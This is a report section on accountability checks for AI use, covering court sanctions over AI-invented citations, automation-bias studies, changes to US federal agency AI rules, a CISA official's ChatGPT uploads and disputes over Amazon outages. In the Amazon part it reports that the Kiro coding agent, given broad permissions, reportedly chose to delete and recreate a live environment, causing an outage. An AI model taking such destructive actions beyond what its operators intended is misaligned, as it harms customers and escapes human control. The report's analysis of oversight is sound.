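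In November, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) also reports this result. Brinsa writes that the judge treated the firm's policy and training as the exceptional circumstances that excuse a firm from joint responsibility. More ethics training would have been redundant for Rollo, who already led such training at the firm.

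Nothing stopped the brief from going out unchecked. Lack of knowledge can't explain this failure, since Rollo probably knew more about AI's errors than most lawyers. The policy, as Brinsa describes it, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, but Rollo was an experienced lawyer, so it apparently allowed the user and the reviewer to be the same person. A rule that another lawyer must open every cited case before filing would have been an approval gate. It might have caught the errors if the second lawyer did more than the junior lawyer and the paralegal seem to have done.

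Sparing the firm encourages other firms to write policies and train people, which is useful. But a firm that has done both now has less to fear from the next bad brief, and so less reason to pay for a second check, even though it is better placed than any single partner to require one. The ruling therefore does not prove that the firm's controls were adequate.

### Certification or existing duties

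Some courts have added duties that apply specifically to AI. In April 2025, after a party in An v. Archblock cited false authorities, the Delaware Court of Chancery denied the motion and issued its *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the court as going a step further than others. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks such orders, reports that another judge required a self-represented plaintiff to certify any future use of AI, despite no clear sign of invented material. UNC Law Library reports a 2026 rule change in one state, under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

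The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided against an AI rule in 2024 and instead reminded lawyers that they must check all filings for accuracy. In a 2026 opinion, it explained that its existing rules were enough to deter misconduct with AI. It can discipline lawyers for conduct unbecoming a member of the bar, and it has inherent power to punish abuse of the courts.

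The two approaches overlap, because a lawyer's signature under Rule 11 already certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry. A separate certificate might still help by reminding the lawyer to check just before filing and by making ignorance a poor excuse afterwards. A requirement to disclose AI use would alert the judge and the opponent to briefs that need closer examination. That could help them detect errors, but it depends on honest disclosure by lawyers who may have something to hide.

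Measuring the effect of certification would require comparing the rate of false citations before and after a court adopts it, preferably alongside a similar court that doesn't. Charlotin's database can't be used for this because a court that asks about AI may find more errors simply by asking. Leiske v. Kidd came before the same court and judge as An v. Archblock less than a year later, but it provides little evidence about certification's effect because the earlier order bound only the party who had cited false law. The rule change that UNC Law Library reports would be a better test, since it covers everyone who files.

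### Errors from judges' chambers

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors from AI. An opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey in a securities case misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. An order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi, which temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs in public education, named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Lawyers pointed out the errors in both rulings.

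The judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, released that October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the chambers' policy. A law clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges wrote that their rulings had gone out before their chambers' usual review. The immediate problem was therefore that the rulings had not been through the review, however good that review is at catching errors.

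Neals had banned AI for research and drafting only by word of mouth, so he then put the ban in writing. Wingate began requiring a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reached him, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Wingate's rule is an approval gate and looks stronger, because the printouts show that someone at least found each case, and a missing one is easy to notice. Neither step alone would prevent staff from publishing the wrong draft. To prevent that, the court's filing system would need to block any order that lacks the second clerk's approval.

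### Does accountability make people check?

Psychologists studied this question long before chatbots, mostly in flight simulators. They use "automation bias" to mean relying on an automated aid instead of looking at the evidence. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had an aid that told them what to do. The aid gave no warning of six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 among students without it. On another six, the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges. Students followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of these, even though they knew that the gauges were always right.

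Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. This complicates any duty of diligence, because people perform better with the tool but are worse at noticing its mistakes.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then tested whether holding people accountable for their work would help. In a similar simulated flight task, they made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than students who were not accountable.

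Later experiments partly support this. In Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but not when the researchers held them accountable.

Professionals respond less to being held accountable. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but that comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots' result is probably the closer match to a lawyer's position, because pilots, like Rollo, already answer for their mistakes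 outside any experiment.

A second difficulty is that the penalty can come long after the work. In Leiske v. Kidd, ten months passed between the brief and the fine. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that earlier experiments were short and had an authority figure present, so they can't show how long the effect of accountability lasts. Wilkins told half of 40 participants to expect an interview after a computer game and found differences on three of eleven measures, which is suggestive at best.

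Recent experiments with generative AI mostly vary the tools and warnings that people get, not the consequences of a mistake, but they do show how hard checking is. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they often left their own ratings unchanged. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people verified facts that an AI had extracted from documents. An AI-written explanation made them quicker but less likely to detect errors.

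Warnings seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 400 people received AI advice while answering law-school admission questions and estimating quantities in images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only hinted at the answer. Such measures changed people's awareness more readily than their behavior, and some made people rely less on both good and bad advice. A certificate that only reminds lawyers that AI makes mistakes could easily have the same weakness.

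Incentives may matter more than reminders, but fines alone are a weak incentive. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours at $300 an hour, or $900. If an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, and a court would penalize half of those errors, a $2,500 fine adds an expected cost of only 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,500 = $62.50. If the lawyer would also suffer $50,000 in damage to reputation and future income, the expected cost of that damage is $1,250, which makes the $900 check worthwhile. But if better AI cuts the chance of an error to 1%, that expected cost falls to $250, and a purely self-interested lawyer stops checking.

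The figures are hypothetical, but the problem is general. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. It also notes that human inspectors miss rare errors disproportionately often. The mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) suggests rewarding the check itself, which has the most effect on workers who are moderately good at checking but have little reason to do it. A law firm could do this by counting time spent on citation checks as billable hours.

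Accountability may also lead people to avoid AI instead of checking it. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) classified 207 cases in which professionals described and justified how they used AI at work. Of those who avoided it, 93.7% appealed to accountability, compared with 20.6% of those who used it to produce work. People's justifications are not always their reasons, but the gap suggests that those who feel most responsible often don't use AI to produce work that needs checking.

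A court's filing system could automate part of the check by looking up every citation and refusing any brief that cites a nonexistent case. This gate would cover every filing, including those by people without a lawyer, and it would have stopped the brief in Mata. But it would have accepted Rollo's corrected brief, which cited real cases and described them falsely.

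## How US federal agencies' AI rules changed from 2024 to 2026

Most courts let lawyers use AI and hold them responsible for it afterwards, but US federal agencies must complete a list of safeguards, including an independent review, before starting their most consequential uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued the first version of these rules in a March 2024 memo and replaced it with a new memo in April 2025. Both memos apply to the same agencies, so comparing them shows fairly precisely what the government loosened.

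### The 2024 memo

Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued the first memo, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). It required safeguards for two kinds of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

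An appendix listed uses, from running safety systems in dams to screening job applicants, that agencies had to presume were in one of these groups. Only an agency's chief AI officer could decide that a listed use did not belong. The officer had to base the decision on a documented risk assessment and tell OMB about the decision within 30 days.

Before using such AI, an agency had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone not involved in its development evaluate the results. Afterwards, it had to monitor the system, review it at least once a year and train the staff who operated it. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to check whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, consult affected communities and notify people when AI led to a decision against them. It had to offer an appeal and, where practicable, a human alternative.

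Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put all this in place or stop using the AI. OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year. The chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer could not delegate this power, and the agency had to publish a summary of each waiver.

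By mid-December, agencies had identified 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses, and 206 of them (91%) had received extensions, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. That share makes compliance look worse than it was, because a use missing only one safeguard still needed an extension. The official summary *AI in Action* reports impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Independent evaluation was among the safeguards for which agencies most often wanted more time, according to MeriTalk's *Feds double AI use cases in 2024 to 1700*.

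OMB replaced the memo four months after its deadline, when many of the extensions were probably still in effect. The memo's full requirements therefore never applied to most of the riskiest uses, and nobody knows how well they would have worked.

### What the 2025 memo changed

Young's successor, Russell Vought, issued the replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It merged the two groups into a single category, "high-impact" AI.

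| Rule | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | AI output is a principal basis for a decision affecting rights or safety | Much the same, in one category | Kept |
| Listed purposes | Presumption applies if AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | Presumption applies if AI is a principal basis for the decision | Narrowed |
| Ruling out a listed use | Chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | Loosened |
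| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 | Delayed |
| Stopping noncompliant AI | Required | Required | Kept |
| Pilots | Encouraged as a last stage of testing; no general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer | Exemption added |
| Testing, impact assessment, training, human oversight, appeals | Required | Required, in less detail | Mostly kept |
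| Independent review | Must confirm that the AI works and that benefits outweigh risks | Must identify concerns or gaps in the impact assessment | Weakened |
| Checking for worse performance by demographic group | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement | Removed |
| Notice of an adverse AI decision; opt-out | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Not required | Removed |
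| Public input | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate | Weakened |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer only, on two grounds, with a public summary | Same | Kept |
| Risk acceptance | No signature specified | A named official signs | Added |

Most of the safeguards remained, at least in outline, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the new guidance as similar to the old. The rules on which uses need the safeguards loosened more than the safeguards themselves. An agency can avoid most of the safeguards without a waiver by classifying a use as not high-impact or running it as a pilot.

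The new signature also moves the decision closer to the people who want to use the AI. Vought tells agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose the official accountable for the results of the AI use. That official will know the use well but has a stake in approving it. The official must receive the independent reviewer's comments before signing, but the memo doesn't require the official to follow them. The signature is still an approval gate, but with less of the separation between user and approver that GAO's standards recommend.

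The two deadlines are 16 months apart, but a use with a full one-year extension already had until December 2025, so the new memo gave it only about four more months. For a use that had met the first deadline, however, the new memo removed the old duty at once, and the new one did not take effect for a year.

### A benefits-fraud model under both memos

Suppose an agency uses a model that scores benefit claims from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud. An investigator reads the file for each claim that scores above 90 and decides whether to stop the claimant's payments.

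Fraud detection was on the 2024 list, and the score significantly influences whose payments stop, so the agency had to presume that the model was rights-impacting. It had to check whether the model wrongly flagged some groups, such as older claimants, more often than others. If the model contributed to stopping someone's payments, the agency had to tell them and explain how to appeal, though it could delay this during an active investigation. It did not have to consult suspects or let them opt out, because Young made exceptions for fraud work. The chief AI officer could still have decided that the model was not rights-impacting by finding that the investigator's reading of the file, not the score, was the principal basis for the decision.

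Fraud detection is also on the 2025 list, but only where AI serves as a principal basis for the decision. An agency whose investigators read every file can now argue that the presumption does not apply. If that argument succeeds, M-25-21 requires no testing, impact assessment or appeal for the model, although other laws may require them.

If the agency labels the model high-impact, it must test the model and offer human review of appeals where appropriate, but it no longer has to tell claimants about the score. Someone whose payments stopped because the model confused two people with the same name might appeal without knowing what to dispute.

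The agency could also pilot the model on real claimants in one region. Under M-25-21, agencies should let people opt in and out of pilots "when possible", but an agency looking for fraud would probably not consider that possible.

The investigator's review is weaker protection than it sounds. The score determines who is investigated, and an investigator who expects fraud may miss the model's mistakes, as experts often did when they reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos.

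### What agencies had done by April 2026

Federal agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is 69% more than the 2,133 uses listed in OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* by late January 2025, 351 of which were rights- or safety-impacting. GovExec reports a 105% increase because it compares the 2025 total with an early count for 2024.

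Agencies flagged 12.3% of their AI uses as risky in 2025, down from 16.5% in 2024, although the number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Part of the fall comes from NASA, which began counting research projects and went from 18 uses to 425, only one of which is high-impact. Without NASA, the share fell from about 16% to about 14%.

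Brookings could match 207 of the uses flagged in 2024 with entries in the next inventory. Under the new memo, agencies kept 175 of them in the high-impact category and downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Some of the downgraded uses were sensitive, such as sorting threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also moved eight uses into the high-impact category.

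Agencies also listed 110 AI uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They labeled about four times as many uses high-impact. FedScoop found in agencies' compliance plans that their procedures for deciding whether a use was high-impact varied in complexity.

When the April 3 deadline arrived, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the risk questions for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent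 review was unfinished.

Other agencies reclassified high-impact uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for both of its deployed high-impact uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. Both agencies' changes may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom used to decide anyone's rights, but they also removed the duty to finish the safeguards just as it was due.

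The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security (DHS) had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop. DHS agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by their faces. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that parts of the Justice Department described their assessments as still in progress.

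Brookings reported that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the government-wide 2025 inventory lacked some of the required risk information. This is a serious reporting failure, but it doesn't show that 85% lacked safeguards, because an agency can run a test without recording it in the inventory. Agencies had also published many of the entries before the April deadline.

FedScoop found only one waiver in use, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department had waived the tool's independent review but classed it as not high-impact, so it probably didn't need a waiver. Some agencies tightly restrict waivers. The National Archives, for instance, allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

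A low number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance when agencies have easier ways to avoid the requirements for high-impact AI. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a listed use is not high-impact. But a waiver also requires a written finding by the chief AI officer, based on a risk assessment, and yearly recertification, whereas another official can decide that a listed use is not high-impact with a written notice. Pilots are even harder to track because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) applies the risk questions only to fully deployed high-impact uses. Brookings found that nearly 60% of uses with a known stage were pilots or still in development.

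### The case for the change and the objections

In his memo, Vought blamed "bureaucratic bottlenecks" for slow AI adoption. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer attributed a widening gap in AI adoption largely to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement.

Brookings' interviews with federal technologists partly support this. The technologists described a risk-averse culture and trouble with procurement, but also a shortage of technical staff and budgets that agencies must plan years ahead. Shorter safeguards would not fix the staffing and budget problems. Reported AI uses also roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, before the 2025 memo, although clearer reporting instructions explain some of that growth. OMB had extended the deadline for most flagged uses, so the 2024 safeguards had little opportunity to slow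 agencies down.

Critics mainly object to the "principal basis" test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler thought it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. The criticism is fair, but it applies to both memos, because M-24-10 used the same test in its definitions. Vought also put the test into the presumption, so agencies can now use it to avoid the question of risk at an earlier stage.

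In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, sought to reassure "overly cautious" agencies by advising them that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and logic provides the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets the job and still be exempt from the safeguards.

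OPM's reasoning holds only if the official actually reviews the data. An agency could check this by recording how often officials depart from the AI's recommendation, much as Hsu and colleagues suggest for banks. If officials almost never depart from it, the AI is probably the principal basis for their decisions.

OPM's advice interprets M-25-21 and does not replace it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo on buying language models, also treats M-25-21 as still in force. It adds separate requirements that the models be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, as GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* explains. In 2026, GAO recommended that OMB fully address AI's privacy risks by updating its guidance or helping agencies share more information. OMB did not comment on GAO's draft.

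### An exception at CISA

Both memos concern AI that helps make consequential decisions. Agencies separately control which chatbots their staff may use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that helps defend federal networks, blocks ChatGPT for anyone without an exception. Its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had an exception in 2025.

That summer Gottumukkala uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT and set off several automated security warnings, according to four DHS officials cited in Politico (Sakellariadis, 2026). The files were not classified but were marked "for official use only" (TechRepublic, *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*). Other employees could not use the tool at the time, and DHS began reviewing whether the uploads had harmed government security (SC Media, *CISA acting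 director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*). LexisNexis noted that the result of the review was unconfirmed. Senator Grassley, to whom the two federal judges had explained their AI errors, also wrote to CISA about the uploads.

CISA spokesperson Marci McCarthy said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited", according to MeriTalk's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*. This is compatible with Politico's account, because an official can have permission to use a tool and still put the wrong files into it.

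The exception lifted the block for one person, leaving that person's judgment as the main protection. The security warnings flagged the uploads, but too late to retrieve the files.

Exempting a few employees from a block barely changes the share of staff it covers, but can have a much larger effect on the share of harmful uses it prevents. Suppose an agency with 1,000 employees blocks a chatbot for all but ten of them. The block still covers 99% of staff. If those ten are senior officials who handle a fifth of the sensitive files, and every file is equally likely to end up in the chatbot once its handler has access, the block prevents only 80% of the leaks it would prevent without the exemption.

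The waiver rules in M-25-21 probably did not apply, because putting contracting documents into a chatbot is not in itself a high-impact use, but they would have been a reasonable model. A waiver covers a specific use of AI, whereas this exception appears to have covered a person. Under similar rules, someone would have had to record which task required the public version of ChatGPT and why, and CISA would have had to publish a summary. Instead, the public learned of the exception from Politico about five months after the warnings.

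## The dispute over sign-off for AI-assisted code at Amazon

Federal agencies' safeguards apply mainly before staff start using an AI system. Software companies can also require approval after the AI has done its work, when an engineer wants to add a change to a live system. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (March 2026), junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied introducing such a rule.

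### The December interruption

The dispute began in mid-December 2025 with a 13-hour outage of a tool customers use to track their spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

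Amazon published a rebuttal on February 20, 2026, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions for using a system) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident "entirely false", though a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

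Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but it is less clear that a person would have. Brent Ellis, a Forrester analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, points out that human operators know roughly what they should leave alone, whereas an AI uses whatever it can reach to achieve its goal. If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both the excessive permissions and the agent's choice, so it involved both "user error" and "AI error".

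Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to the systems that customers use. This approval gate controls who gets access, but not necessarily what an agent does with it.

### The March outage and the briefing note

On March 5, 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon attributed the failure to an erroneous "software code deployment". It was one of four severe incidents on the retail site in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend the normally optional weekly operations meeting on March 10.

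A briefing note for that meeting, seen by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each did widespread damage. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics and named new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", as a contributing factor.

The newspaper quoted these phrases directly but paraphrased the sentence about sign-off, writing that junior and mid-level engineers "require" senior sign-off. This could describe a new rule, an old one or something Treadwell thought they needed. Other outlets removed the ambiguity. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, for example, presented the requirement as new and in force, and omitted Amazon's denial.

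The note also changed before the meeting. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times viewed two versions, and the later one no longer mentioned generative AI. CNBC reported that Treadwell planned to introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site.

### Amazon's denial

In its second rebuttal, on March 11, Amazon wrote that only one of the incidents discussed had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false". According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the company also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

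Amazon knows its own rules better than a newspaper does, and thousands of its engineers could contradict a false denial. But it also sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in how people explain its outages. The Financial Times had the documents, but a briefing note shows what an executive planned or believed, not what engineers later had to do. Treadwell may have proposed the sign-off and then dropped it, perhaps when the reference to generative AI was removed from the note. Both accounts would then be roughly true, but nobody has confirmed this.

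The note concerned AI-*assisted* changes, while Amazon denied that the incidents involved AI-*written* code. An engineer who acts on a chatbot's bad advice has made an AI-assisted change even if the engineer wrote every line. Amazon's claim that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept, since by its own account the AI tool gave the wrong advice. The company's other explanation, that its systems let one team's mistake spread too far, is compatible with AI having contributed.

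Amazon has said it has seen no compelling evidence that AI makes incidents more common, but it gave no data that outsiders could check, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Checking the claim would require knowing what share of all code changes AI assisted. If AI was involved in one of the four severe incidents that week, that is fewer than expected if it assisted half of all changes, but more than expected if it assisted a tenth. Even if that share were known, four incidents would be too few to settle the question.

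Amazon had also cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that claim.

### The 90-day reset and what followed

Around the same time, Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported that Amazon had begun a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV's summary of the report, the reset covered 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect retail customers. Engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them.

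This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule applied to every change to those systems, with or without AI assistance. Such a rule would also be easier to enforce, because everyone can see which system a change affects. A reviewer can't tell from a finished change whether its author consulted a chatbot, so a sign-off for AI-assisted changes depends on honest disclosure, as courts' disclosure rules do.

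If the 90 days began around the March 10 meeting, they ended in early June. Amazon has not said publicly whether it kept the double reviews or whether outages fell.

That same month, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that approval fatigue makes human approval of agents' actions unreliable (Hembree, 2026, *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*). He prefers "accountability end to end", in which each agent has its own identity, narrow permissions and a log showing whom it acted for. If an agent writes a script that causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible. This approach backs a duty of diligence with automated limits. Hembree notes that it also suits a company that wants customers to run thousands of agents.

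Brandwine's argument makes a permanent sign-off for all AI-assisted code look unlikely. It does not reverse the reset, though, because reviewing a finished change differs from approving an agent's every step. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use. The revision does not add a check, though it may weaken the incentive to use AI for its own sake.

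### Does outside approval make changes safer?

Software companies argued about sign-offs long before coding agents. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research program at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) examined formal processes that require an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. Respondents whose organizations had such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in the live system.

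DORA's explanation is that approval delays lead teams to release larger batches of changes less often. A large batch can break more things at once, and its faults are harder to trace. The survey data supported this explanation, and DORA concluded that companies that respond to outages with heavier approvals will probably make matters worse.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because DORA's performance groups depend partly on speed. Fowler's *State Of Dev Ops Report* describes elite teams as deploying many times a day and low performers as taking months. A process that makes people wait will push a team toward the low group even if it prevents every failure.

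The finding on change fail rates is more relevant, but it is a correlation between survey answers. Organizations with fragile old systems probably both have more failed changes and require more approvals, which could hide a real benefit of approval. The 2019 report also states that earlier research found heavy approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that heavy approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because the program's 2018 book, also called *Accelerate*, reports no correlation in a passage quoted by Sysdesign Wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*.

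A review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) points in a similar direction, using data on technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Changes were the root cause of 24% of high-severity incidents. The firms' advisory boards had approved over 90% of the major changes reviewed, and the FCA suspected that the boards were acting more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that some boards had not rejected a single change.

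A board can be useful even if it approves most changes. If 8 of every 100 changes are faulty, a perfect board approves 92. Engineers may also prepare more carefully when they expect questions. The FCA itself found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. Still, major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. Workshop participants said this was because major changes are complex and hard to split up, which fits DORA's warning about large batches.

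As an alternative, DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change during development and that automated tests run on it. Peer review still ensures that nobody approves their own work, and a colleague is more likely than a distant board to understand the change. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* also links effective change management to more automation and less manual approval. Google Cloud, Puppet and CircleCI all sell tools for automating software delivery, so none is a neutral source on this.

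A senior engineer who works on the same code is closer to DORA's peer reviewer than to its outside board, so critics can't simply cite DORA against Amazon's reported sign-off. That reviewer might well have recognized the outdated wiki advice, provided the change showed what the engineer had relied on. In the December incident, a code review might never have happened, because the agent was acting directly on a running system.

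### How much can one senior engineer review?

All of this research predates coding agents, which change the amount of code that needs review. The recent evidence on this change is mostly testimony. In 2025, Amazon engineers described teams that had shrunk by half but still had to deliver as much code, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. The programmer Simon Willison said that with AI tools, code review "is most of the job". Tech Brew reports that companies can now generate far more software than they can easily review. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research replies that AI code should be compared with the human error rate. That comparison is fair for a single change, but a team that makes twice as many changes at the same error rate produces twice as many faults.

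Suppose a senior engineer has five hours a day for reviews and spends 30 minutes on each, enough for 10 changes. The team used to produce 10 changes a day, and with AI it produces 20. If each review still takes 30 minutes, the queue grows by 10 a day. After 20 working days, 200 changes are waiting, and a new one takes 20 working days to reach the front. Engineers would probably respond by bundling several changes into one request, which produces the large batches that DORA warns about.

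The reviewer could instead spend 15 minutes on each change, or spend 30 minutes on each of the 10 riskiest and let the rest through without review. The table is based on the assumptions that 5% of changes are faulty, that a reviewer catches 60% of faults in 30 minutes and 40% in 15, and that the riskiest half of the changes contains 80% of the faulty ones.

| Arrangement | Faulty changes per day | Share caught | Faulty changes released per day |
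|---|---|---|---|
| 10 changes, 30 minutes each | 0.5 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 20 changes, 15 minutes each | 1.0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 20 changes, riskiest 10 reviewed for 30 minutes each | 1.0 | 48% | 0.52 |

Halving the review time triples the number of faults released, although the team's output only doubles. Reviewing only the riskiest half of the changes releases slightly fewer faults, but only if the team can tell which changes are risky. If that half contained less than two thirds of the faulty changes, a shorter review of every change would catch more.

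A rule like the one in the reset needs even more reviewers. Two reviews for each of 20 changes make 40 reviews a day, which would take all the review time of four such engineers. If only a quarter of the changes affect critical systems, the rule requires 10 reviews a day. Two engineers could share these and still have half their review time left for other changes.

Automated tests can reduce the number of faults before review begins. In the example, tests that caught two thirds of faulty changes would bring the 15-minute arrangement back to 0.20 faults released a day, if the reviewer still caught 40% of the rest. That 40% is optimistic, because faults that pass the tests are likely to be ones a hurried reviewer would also miss.

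## Permission prompts in coding agents

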